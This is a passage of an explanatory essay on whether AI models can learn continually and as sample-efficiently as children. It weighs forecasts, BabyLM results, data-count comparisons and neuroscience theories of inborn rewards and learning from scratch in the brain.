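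Lampinen also thinks that a combination may be enough. A system could write down notes and inferences, retrieve them when needed and periodically distil the useful ones into its weights. He argues that the obstacle is often the cost and difficulty of updating large models frequently, not a failure of the methods, and the cost is falling because smaller models keep getting better. But he takes seriously the possibility that engineers will have to remove the sharp boundary between the context window and the weights, so that learning can happen at every speed in between. That would probably take longer because it means replacing a design the whole industry relies on.

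### Was 2026 the year?

Several people who work on AI or follow it closely have dated a solution:

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | a good chance that a single model can learn on the job | early 2027 to early 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | an even chance of flexible learning during use | end of 2028 |
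| Dwarkesh Patel, June 2025 | an even chance of learning any white-collar job as a person does | 2032 |

By early October 2026, Douglas's prediction looked likely to fail. In late May, Lampinen wrote that there was still no universal recipe for carrying what a model learns in one context over to others. In August, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described models that keep notes in text files between sessions, and he didn't think such models could do whole jobs as competently as people. The year had almost three months left, and a company may have unpublished results. But Liu's requirements are demanding, and none of the methods published by then had been shown to meet them in a leading model.

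People could disagree about whether continual learning has been solved, because the first version will probably be poor. Patel expects AI companies to release something broken long before a model learns like a person. Kokotajlo describes a gradual change in which developers add a round of training on recent work every week, then every day, and only later find a more elegant method. A company could announce after the first of these steps that it had solved continual learning, even though Patel's editor would still be better than its model at learning what his audience likes.

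Patel also used recent history to argue that simple ideas take a long time to get working. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, about a year and a half after GPT-4 (Patel says two years), although the basic idea of rewarding a model for correct answers to maths and programming problems sounds obvious in retrospect. Mowshowitz replied that once the idea was known to work, full implementation took only about four months. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, similarly concluded from this case that a limitation like this one can hold until someone discovers "a magic trick". In both accounts, the engineering was quick and the time needed to find the right idea was uncertain.

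Kokotajlo's date is earlier because he expects AI to help find a way for models to keep learning after training. He and Patel roughly agree about when AI will be able to handle long computer tasks by itself. Kokotajlo thinks such systems will then speed up AI research so much that an advance that would otherwise come in 2032 arrives within the same year. Greenblatt likewise expects AI to automate AI research before it learns from experience as efficiently as the best people do. If they are right, frozen models could develop the missing feature themselves, and copying it from the brain would take less time as the models improved. If important research requires the kind of learning Byrnes describes, the models will get stuck on this problem, and people will have to solve it.

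## Learning from small amounts of data

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Even a model that kept learning after its release would make a poor employee if it needed a thousand examples of every new task. Today's models seem to need far more data than people do. Pessimists conclude that people learn by a better method, which nobody knows how to replicate. Optimists answer that the usual comparisons ignore most of what people learn from, or that developers can supply the extra data.

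### Words heard and words read

The most common comparison sets the words a child hears against the text used to train a model. BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on human amounts of text, allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, its main model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens:

15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

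This comparison mixes tokens with words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so the ratio in words is closer to 110,000. The figure for the child is also rough. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a blog post that takes the optimists' side, cites recordings in which young children heard a few million adult words a year, which would add up to tens of millions by age 12. Patel assumes 2,000 words an hour, heard or read, and gets about 200 million by adulthood. None of these corrections makes much difference to a ratio this large.

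More importantly, the ratio keeps growing. It was about 14,000 for Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. It grew about tenfold in the next two years because developers had more text and using it helped, not because models became worse at learning. The ratio therefore measures how much text developers chose to use, and a model might reach the same level with less.

### Counting what a child sees

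Children don't learn only from words. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and by the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake:

2 × 10⁶ × 10 × 5.76 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

That is over 50 times as much as 10 trillion tokens of text, stored at two bytes each.

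*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects his figures. Measurements of guinea pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 10 bytes. Because the two eyes see mostly the same things, the post counts the second eye as adding only a fifth to the data from the first. On these assumptions, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The post also assumes that a token holds four bits, which puts Llama 3's training text at 6 × 10¹³ bits, so the child has received 40 times as much data.

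Measuring further inside the brain reverses the result again. A pseudonymous commenter on Patel's essay about sample efficiency, orbital-decay, says the brain as a whole handles only tens of bits a second. At 50 bits a second, a child would take in 10¹⁰ bits in 12 years.

| What is counted | Child | Llama 3's text | Who gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words or tokens | 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | the model, 150,000 times |
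| Bits leaving the eyes | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹³ | the child, 40 times |
| Bits at 50 a second | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹³ | the model, 6,000 times |

Counting bits from the eyes is an odd way to measure how much data a person learns from. At the corrected rate, a minute spent looking around a familiar room counts for as much as 180 million tokens of text, which is more than all the words a person encounters in childhood.

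Children born blind provide a better test, because they should learn much less if the amount of visual data explains how children learn from so few words. In a comment under the same post, Byrnes writes that people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as intelligent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He also writes that vision makes up over 99% of the data reaching the brain, though he hadn't double-checked the figure. If the figure is right, a blind 12-year-old has received less than half as many bits as Llama 3's training text contains. But if the other senses together carry about as much data as vision, which is the post's own guess, the blind child has still received far more data than Llama 3.

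Blind children even learn words for seeing. In *Language and Experience* (1985), the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind girl who used "look" to mean exploring with her hands. When someone told her to look up, she raised her hands.

The evidence is mixed. In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, though their ability to solve unfamiliar problems is often normal. Still, it is hard to argue that children need all the visual data they receive to become generally intelligent.

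Blind children still handle objects, ask questions and get answers, so the quality of their experience may matter more than the quantity. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern accepts that this could account for the entire gap, but objects that what children choose to look at and ask about doesn't seem very informative.

### Sixty-one hours of one child's life

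Researchers can give a machine the data a child receives instead of estimating it. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), using 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy in Australia wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover about 1% of his waking hours. The researchers extracted 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things his parents said to him.

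Their network learned by association. It turned each frame and each utterance into a list of numbers, and training made the two lists more alike if the frame and the utterance had occurred together, and less alike if they hadn't. Nobody gave it any rules about language or told it which object a word referred to.

To test the network, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the boy's videos, only one of which showed a ball. It chose the right frame about 62% of the time over 22 words, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored about 67%. When the test used clean pictures of objects that the boy had never seen, the network's score fell to about 35%.

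So a general-purpose method can learn the meanings of some nouns from a small part of one child's experience. But the comparison with CLIP favors the small network, because the test frames came from the same house and camera as its training data. The researchers also gave the network written transcripts, whereas a baby has to pick words out of continuous speech. And learning 22 nouns is far less than a two-year-old can do, since a two-year-old can combine words and use them to ask for things.

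### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM tests grammar much more thoroughly. Since 2023, teams have competed to train the best model on 100 million words, or on 10 million in a harder version. The organisers provide a collection that includes conversations with children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles, but teams may use other text.

The main test, called BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing gives 50%. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, collected the results:

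| Learner | Words in training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the best entry | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults' pooled answers | | 96% |

GPT-BERT scores close to an individual adult after training on a childhood's worth of text. But ten times more data added only five points, and the models do much worse on constructions that children rarely hear. English speakers turn "the boy who can swim is laughing" into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, "is", to the front, which gives "is the boy who can swim laughing?" A learner that moved the first auxiliary verb instead would ask "can the boy who swim is laughing?" Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly beat chance on forming questions, even though children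 seem to process syntax like adults by about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words.

They also found no consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on Wikipedia. They take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently, since one would expect a model that learned like a child to benefit from the speech children hear. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because linguists disagree about how much speech addressed to children helps them learn.

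The limit on words also allows more training than it seems to, because repeated text counts only once. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) explains that going through a thousand-word article ten times uses only a thousand words of the allowance but gives the model ten thousand words of exposure. The rules since 2025 permit about ten passes, so a model with 100 million words of text can train on a billion. Children hear most sentences once, although they may replay some in memory.

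The third round, in 2025, suggests that progress is slowing. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compared the entries with versions of GPT-BERT, the previous winner. On a set of language tasks, the best entry trained on 10 million words scored 58.3, and GPT-BERT scored 57.3. With 100 million words, the best entry scored 58.4, and GPT-BERT scored 63.0. New training objectives and network designs helped more than the most popular idea, which was to arrange the text from easy to difficult.

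Training with images or with feedback from a larger model hasn't helped much either. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) note in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the announcement of the fourth round, that no entry trained with images beat the organisers' own models, and no entry trained with feedback beat the best one trained on text alone. However, the images came from captioned collections, which don't resemble what a child sees in a day.

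The fourth round adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese, and teams will present their results in Budapest in late October 2026. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by early May the leaderboard's best score on a grammar test in any of these languages was 80.75%, on English BLiMP in the 100-million-word contest. GPT-BERT had already reached 86%.

The 150,000-fold ratio should be read alongside a 2025 result from Charpentier and colleagues, who found that some entries did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Trillions of extra words had therefore barely improved performance on this kind of grammar. These small models were much weaker on knowledge of the world, where they scored close to chance, and on other tests of language understanding. They also couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in their input. The gap between children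 and machines thus seems fairly small for basic grammar and very large for almost everything else that makes language models useful.

### Savings from size and better training

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. It has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, and *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares this with the rumoured 10 trillion parameters of Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. If a synapse corresponds to a parameter, the brain is 15 times bigger.

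The researchers behind Chinchilla provided a formula that shows how much this could help. It predicts a model's error *L* from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*E* is the error that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from experiments. The second term is the cost of having too small a model, and the third is the cost of having too little data. For a fixed amount of computation, which is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, the error is lowest when

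α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Now make the model infinitely large, so that the second term disappears, and reduce the data until the error is back where it was. The data can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that is about 8.5. Making the model 15 times larger, to match the brain, would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 4. *Scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly compares a saving of a factor of about 10 with a gap of a factor of between 1,000 and a million.

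The formula describes ordinary language models that see each piece of text about once, so it can't rule out larger data savings from a different kind of training. Developers have had little reason to look for such savings, because getting new text was cheaper than learning more from old text. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes several methods for learning more from the same text. For example, training on the same text four times works almost as well as having four times as much text.

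*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) describes a method in which a model learns to write one document from a related one, then writes new documents to add to its own training data. In models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, this improved question answering by up to 60% as much as having 20 times as much real text did.

Another method first trains the network on patterns that contain no language. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict changing grids of cells, each grid following its own hidden rule, before training it on any text. After about 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. The patterns helped more than ordinary web text did, even when the web text had ten times as many tokens. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) tested a similar approach in the current BabyLM round and examined several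 kinds of data, including piano music. Its entry scored between 72% and 78% on grammar tests, which is respectable but not better than GPT-BERT's result in English.

Gains have been larger in games. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns to predict a game and plans with those predictions, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It failed badly on others, such as Private Eye, which requires long exploration. It scored 100 on that game, while people score about 70,000.

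Byrnes doesn't think such methods close the gap, because they need less real data only by training repeatedly on stored or imagined data. He writes that AlphaZero might have needed only 100 real games to learn the rules, but the 40 million games it played would still matter for understanding how it learns. A person's waking hours limit her imagined practice as well as her real experience, because she usually isn't taking in much else while she replays a conversation in her head.

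These savings are useful, but even multiplied together they fall far short of 150,000-fold. They also overlap, and nobody has demonstrated all of them together in a large model. However, a machine doesn't have to learn everything Llama 3 contains from as few words as a child gets, because no child learns all of that either.

### Patel's black hole and Sutskever's students

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, which he published in June and later retitled, Patel (2026) made the fullest recent case that the gap matters. He compared AI systems to a galaxy held together by an invisible mass of data. He argues that models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that training efficiency may have changed little.

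Patel's evidence in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay now titled *The data black hole at the center of AI* comes largely from the companies that supply training data. They hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. The model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Patel compares this to a person needing decades of courses from hundreds of professors to learn how to tidy a Word file.

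Patel also points to the short gap between the best models and their freely available competitors, which Epoch AI estimated at four months. Competitors can collect data by questioning a leading model, but they can't see its training tricks. Patel reasons that catching up would be harder if those tricks were responsible for most of the progress. The short gap fits his account, although methods also spread through published papers and researchers who change jobs.

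Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do, meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases. He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best in the world. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble a more extreme version of the first. This would explain why a model can excel on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

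Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. His comparison is less convincing now than it was in 2025, because models have become much better at long programming tasks. But Patel's point still holds if that improvement came from training on many more programming tasks.

The two sides disagree most clearly about driving. Patel notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that even counting 16 years of general experience, Waymo and Tesla have used at least a thousand times more data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes much of this gap to the computer in the car. Tesla's has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, which is less than a thousandth of the number of synapses in the brain. Byrnes replies that nobody can make even a large computer learn as the teenager does. If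 a known algorithm could train for 18 simulated years on games, books and videos and then learn to drive in 30 hours, he thinks somebody would have built such a system, because that would be far easier than what Waymo did. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts that some ideas are missing but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving, could match a human driver.

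### Does pre-training stand in for evolution?

Optimists often say it's unfair to compare a newborn with an untrained network, because evolution has already prepared the child. Karpathy calls pre-training a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point for further learning. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that pre-training falls somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. On this view, comparing 15 trillion tokens with one childhood leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that came before it.

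Prior knowledge helps people learn new tasks quickly. In a 2018 experiment described in the same post, Dubey and colleagues changed a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognizable. People took under two minutes to finish the original but more than 20 to finish the changed version, which they explored almost at random. The change had little effect on a learning program tested on a similar game, because the program started without any information about what ladders are for. But people learn about ladders and keys during their lives, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from evolution.

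Patel objects that evolution can't have passed on what pre-training provides, because the genome is far too small to hold the weights of a large model. Evolution more likely passed on a good way of learning, including what to pay attention to and what to find rewarding. A child isn't born knowing any chemistry or French, whereas a pre-trained model has learned a great deal of both. Orbital-decay replies that children also inherit knowledge through their parents and culture, so a student can learn in a year mathematics that took generations to work out. That is true, but language models train on the same textbooks as students and still need far more of them.

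Sutskever made a related objection. Evolution had a very long time to improve vision and movement, so inherited preparation might explain why people learn those quickly. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. If people learn these from little data too, he argued, they probably have a better learning method in general.

The analogy does fit one part of pre-training. Besides storing facts, the network acquires the ability to learn from examples in its input, which nobody programs in. *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'* (2019) studied this on a small scale. A slow outer process, which corresponds to evolution, trained a network on many tasks until the network could learn a new task of the same kind from few examples. The trained network learned efficiently only within its own domain, while the slow process could be applied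 to any domain. If language models are similar, they will learn quickly when a new task resembles their training and slowly when it doesn't, which is roughly what Patel and Sutskever complain about.

The experiment with grids of cells comes closer to isolating a learning method, because the network learned to infer hidden rules from the patterns but learned no facts about the world. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones. So developers can give a network something like an inherited learning method without inherited knowledge. But the training on grids made later learning only about one and a half times faster, a tiny step if evolution's contribution accounts for most of a 150,000-fold gap.

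If pre-training did everything for a model that evolution did for humans, a pre-trained model should learn a new skill about as easily as an educated adult. Patel thinks it clearly doesn't, since an adult who can program doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. This objection to the analogy is the hardest to answer because it holds even if all 15 trillion tokens count as evolution.

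### Quick learning in context

The best reply is that Patel is looking at the wrong kind of learning. When a developer puts the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool into a model's context window, the model can often use the tool after processing the manual once. Orbital-decay argues that this is the proper comparison with how an educated adult learns, and that models can learn new programming languages this way too.

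Patel himself gave a reason why models learn so much better this way in his October 2025 interview with Karpathy. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has about 1.1 × 10¹² bits of weights if each weight takes 16 bits. That is about 0.075 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, so the model can retain very little of most of what it was trained on. For text in the context window, the same model stores about 320 kilobytes per token, or about 35 million times as much.

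This ability takes a lot of data to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues cite a finding by Olsson and colleagues that the necessary circuits develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 25 to 50 times the amount of text BabyLM allows for a childhood. But a developer has to do this training only once, so an optimist can accept that training is wasteful and still say that the finished model learns from few examples. The strength of this argument depends on whether a model can build up a deep skill in its context, which Byrnes and his readers disagreed about in the case of linear algebra.

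### One training run, many users

A trained model can be copied, so its training data, like the energy used in training, can be divided among all its users. Divided among 150,000 users, Llama 3's training text amounts to as many words per user as a person encounters in childhood, and popular models have hundreds of millions of users. Patel accepts this argument. Nobody would employ a person who had to read all the public code on the internet before writing a program, but a model can do that once and then work in billions of sessions. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that machines could remain a hundred times less sample-efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly.

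Copying helps most with tasks that many people share, and much less when a job depends on one company's customers or on problems that come up only once. Patel thinks software engineering involves enough such work that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, and says he would bet on it.

Some tasks also have hardly any data to learn from. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, points out that the internet has plenty of advice about negotiating or raising money but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary without any games. He argues that even an enormous gain in learning efficiency is useless without any relevant data. But people also start most jobs without such records and learn from their first few weeks. A machine that learned as efficiently as people could do the same once it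 was deployed, so Reed's argument is mainly a reason to doubt that AI can master these jobs before deployment.

### From the data gap to a date

People who agree that something fundamental is missing draw different conclusions about timing. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that AGI isn't close, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes expects the right algorithm, once someone finds it, to need only about one gaming chip, even for training. A commenter under *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* thinks developers could apply such a discovery to their largest models within a year, as they did in 2025 with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The commenter expects AGI even without a discovery, at some point as models grow from ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, though that AGI would learn deep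 skills slowly. By the Chinchilla formula, this hundredfold growth would reduce the data needed by a factor of less than 8.5, so the forecast assumes that models can become capable enough despite learning inefficiently.

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate their own research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Reed doubts this can happen in isolation, because the researchers would need a wide range of real problems to tell which of two learning algorithms was better. But much of the testing for sample efficiency requires no new problems. Researchers can take a skill that models already have, withhold most of the data and see which algorithm still learns it, as the BabyLM teams do with English grammar.

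## Inborn structure and inborn rewards

If evolution gave people a good way of learning, as Patel suspects, the instructions for it had to fit in the genome, which is surprisingly small. Optimists take this as a sign that the instructions for general intelligence are short enough for researchers to find. Pessimists answer that even short instructions can be very hard to find. Some neuroscientists think a large part of these instructions specifies inborn rewards that AI systems lack.

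### What fits in a genome

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compared the information in the genome with the information needed to list the brain's connections, and named the mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

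The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or some 100 trillion connections. Saying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂(10¹¹) bits, about 37, so a full list would need:

10¹⁴ × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and the list doesn't include the strength of each connection. Only a small part of the genome's capacity is available for describing the brain. Adam Marblestone, the former DeepMind neuroscientist, told Patel that people share many genes with yeast because so much of any genome is needed to make a working cell.

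A small worm's genome, by contrast, has enough room to specify which of its neurons connect. The worm has 302 neurons, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, put its genome at about 2 × 10⁸ bits. A table with one bit for every possible connection between those neurons takes 302², or about 91,000 bits, so the genome could hold it about 2,000 times. The wiring is in fact largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

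A mammal's genome has to contain rules instead, which can be much shorter than what they produce. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. A rule can also be an instruction to learn. Zador gives the example of telling a system the rules of Go and having it find the network that plays best.

Zador concluded that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. He explains this by natural selection, since a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will, other things being equal, outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. Learning is useful when the surroundings vary too much for instinct. An animal that eats fruit may be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where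 the trees are. Humans, with their long childhoods, depend on learning more than perhaps any other animal.

The arithmetic shows only that the genome contains rules, not how many of them build finished circuits and how many set up a system that learns. AI researchers would want to know that proportion before trying to copy the rules.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes's answer assigns the two kinds of rule to different parts of the brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), part of a series of posts on AGI safety, he argues that over 90% of the brain by volume starts out useless. He calls this part the learning subsystem. It includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum, the striatum (which helps select actions) and much of the amygdala. Like a network with random weights, it produces signals that help the animal no more often than chance until it has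 learned something.

The remaining part is the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It works from birth, with its own simple senses and inborn reactions, and it produces the rewards that train the rest of the brain. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* similarly describes a learner that can learn almost anything and a steering subsystem that determines what it has to learn.

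Learning from scratch is compatible with a lot of inborn structure. In Byrnes's account, the genome supplies the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns. The steering subsystem can also change with experience, but in a much more limited way. For example, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores one number and doesn't build a model of anything.

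The hard part of the theory is connecting the two subsystems. Ilya Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone gave the example that he would be ashamed if Yann LeCun heard him describe LeCun's theory badly on a podcast, but the human brain evolved before LeCun or podcasts existed. Brain cells come to represent them only during a person's life, so the genome can't specify in advance which cells to connect to shame.

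Marblestone explained Byrnes's solution to Patel with a spider:

1. The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem with its own crude vision, detects something small, dark and high in contrast moving quickly towards the body.
2. Cells in the hypothalamus trigger a flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
3. A group of cells in the amygdala learns to predict the flinch from what was going on in the brain up to a few seconds earlier. Its inputs include the concepts that the cortex has learned, such as "spider".
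4. Later, someone says "there's a spider on your back". The word activates the same concept, and the predictor responds although nothing is moving.

A very simple learning rule is enough for the third step. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if concept *i* is active and 0 if it isn't. The prediction *p* is the sum of the weights of the active concepts, *f* is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 if it doesn't, and *η* sets the speed of learning. Each weight then changes by

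Δwᵢ = η (f − p) xᵢ

Suppose a child meets a spider in the garden and flinches. If the weights start at zero and *η* is 0.5, the weights for "spider" and "garden" both rise to 0.5. On the next two visits to the garden there is no spider and no flinch, so the weight for "garden" falls to 0.25 and then to 0.125. The weight for "spider" stays at 0.5, so the predictor has begun to link the flinch to the spider rather than to the garden.

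The genome therefore has to specify only a crude detector, a reaction and a place where the predictor can form. Learned concepts handle everything the genome couldn't specify in advance. Shame could work the same way, with inborn signs of status or friendliness in place of the moving dot.

Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says it is hard to name the exact next experiment. The mechanism has some support from fruit flies, in which particular dopamine signals train particular groups of cells to predict from smells and other sensations whether food or harm is coming. But that doesn't show that the same arrangement produces human ambition or shame.

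### Many rewards where AI uses few

Marblestone hypothesises that AI researchers have paid too little attention to what a network is trained to do. Engineers prefer mathematically simple objectives, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many specialised objectives for different areas of the brain, which switch on at different ages and so form a curriculum. A baby would first learn to notice faces and eye contact, which would prepare it to learn language and then to learn from what other people know. If he is right, children need so little data partly because their inborn rewards keep directing them to what is most useful to learn next.

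This would also explain how such a small genome can be enough. Patel suggested that a reward function might take one line of Python code. A thousand such lines, at 100 characters each, would come to about 100 kilobytes, or roughly 0.01% of the genome. The instructions for building the learner could also be short, because making it larger takes few new instructions. For example, the code for an eight-layer transformer is hardly longer than the code for a three-layer one.

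AI developers also use the rewards they have in a crude way. When an LLM solves a maths problem during reinforcement learning, the usual methods strengthen every token of the successful attempt, including any useless detours. Brains seem to do something more refined. Neuroscientists have good evidence that many dopamine cells signal an error in predicted reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V(s)* is the total reward the animal expected before the latest step, *V(s′)* is what it expects afterwards, and *γ* makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose a solver puts the probability of success at 0.2, then has an idea that raises it to 0.9. With *γ* at 1 and no reward yet, δ is 0.7, so the brain can strengthen the idea immediately without strengthening the detours.

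Marblestone finds it crazy that LLMs work without such value functions, although he admits he hasn't worked on AI since LLMs took off. He overstates the contrast, because some methods for training LLMs do estimate values. Engineers have also known this equation for decades, and the program that learned Atari games used a version of it. If LLM developers mostly do without it, that is probably because simpler methods run well on their chips, not because they need a discovery from neuroscience.

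Zador and colleagues make a similar complaint about emotions. A speaker who is corrected in public feels embarrassed and avoids the mistake next time. An LLM apologises, but the correction has no emotional consequences for it to learn from. Part of the problem is that an LLM's weights stay fixed after release. A person who couldn't form memories wouldn't improve either, even if they felt embarrassed. Developers do penalise bad answers during training, so the dispute is about how much a richer set of penalties and rewards would add.

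### Newborns, ferrets and random wiring

The behaviour of newborn animals is the oldest evidence for inborn structure. One of Zador's best examples is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig very different tunnels, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them.

These findings refute the idea that animals learn everything, but they don't show where in the brain the inborn ability is. Byrnes can accept any amount of instinct as long as the steering subsystem produces it. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes them run away. He also cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face and limb movements at birth and takes over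 gradually during the first year and beyond.

Experiments on human newborns are also easy to misread. When an adult sticks out his tongue, a newborn may stick out hers, and researchers have argued for decades about whether this is imitation. Babies also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music. By three months, a baby has been awake for about 4 million seconds, so an ability that appears then may well be learned.

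A better test of the cortex is to give part of it the wrong input. Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began doing this with ferrets in the 1980s. In newborn animals, the researchers removed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye, along with the usual input to the hearing part of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the vacant space, so signals about light reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do. In 2000 the group reported that ferrets rewired on one side of the brain treated a light as a light rather than a sound, even when only the rewired side could detect it.

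The experiment is strong evidence that what an area of cortex does depends heavily on its input. But the rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal, and the map of line angles in their auditory cortex was less orderly, so the areas are probably not interchangeable. The experiment also doesn't prove that the cortex learns from scratch, since an inborn circuit useful for both sounds and images is another possible explanation. Zador favours a common circuit of this kind, noting that the visual and auditory cortex have similar wiring.

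Byrnes sees the uniformity of the cortex as a reason to think it learns from scratch. If every area runs roughly the same algorithm, he can't see how one area could handle language and another vision unless each learned to. Engineers have trained the same basic design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and commands for robots, which shows that one algorithm can learn such different tasks.

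His more unusual argument concerns random wiring. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Byrnes doubts that a genome of under a gigabyte could specify the exact inputs of each one, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of similar cells. If the mixing is random, the meaning of the resulting signals can't be fixed in advance, so the cells that receive them can use them only by learning. This is a good argument for the regions where such mixing occurs, but wiring that is random at the scale of single cells could still have inborn order at a larger scale.

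Many scientists reject Byrnes's hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker believe that the cortex contains inborn modules, and Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of the mind, takes a similar view. Byrnes also counts Zador as an opponent, because Zador's 2019 paper discusses the brain as a whole and doesn't address whether the cortex might differ from the brainstem. But the two may not disagree much. Zador says that rat pups are born with a tendency to form maps of space in the hippocampus and then learn the maps themselves. Byrnes would describe that tendency as part of an inborn learning algorithm.

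Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found elegant explanations for one fact after another. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because he also judges which explanations are elegant. A clear case of the cortex producing useful behaviour before it could have learned anything would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

### More cell types in the deep brain

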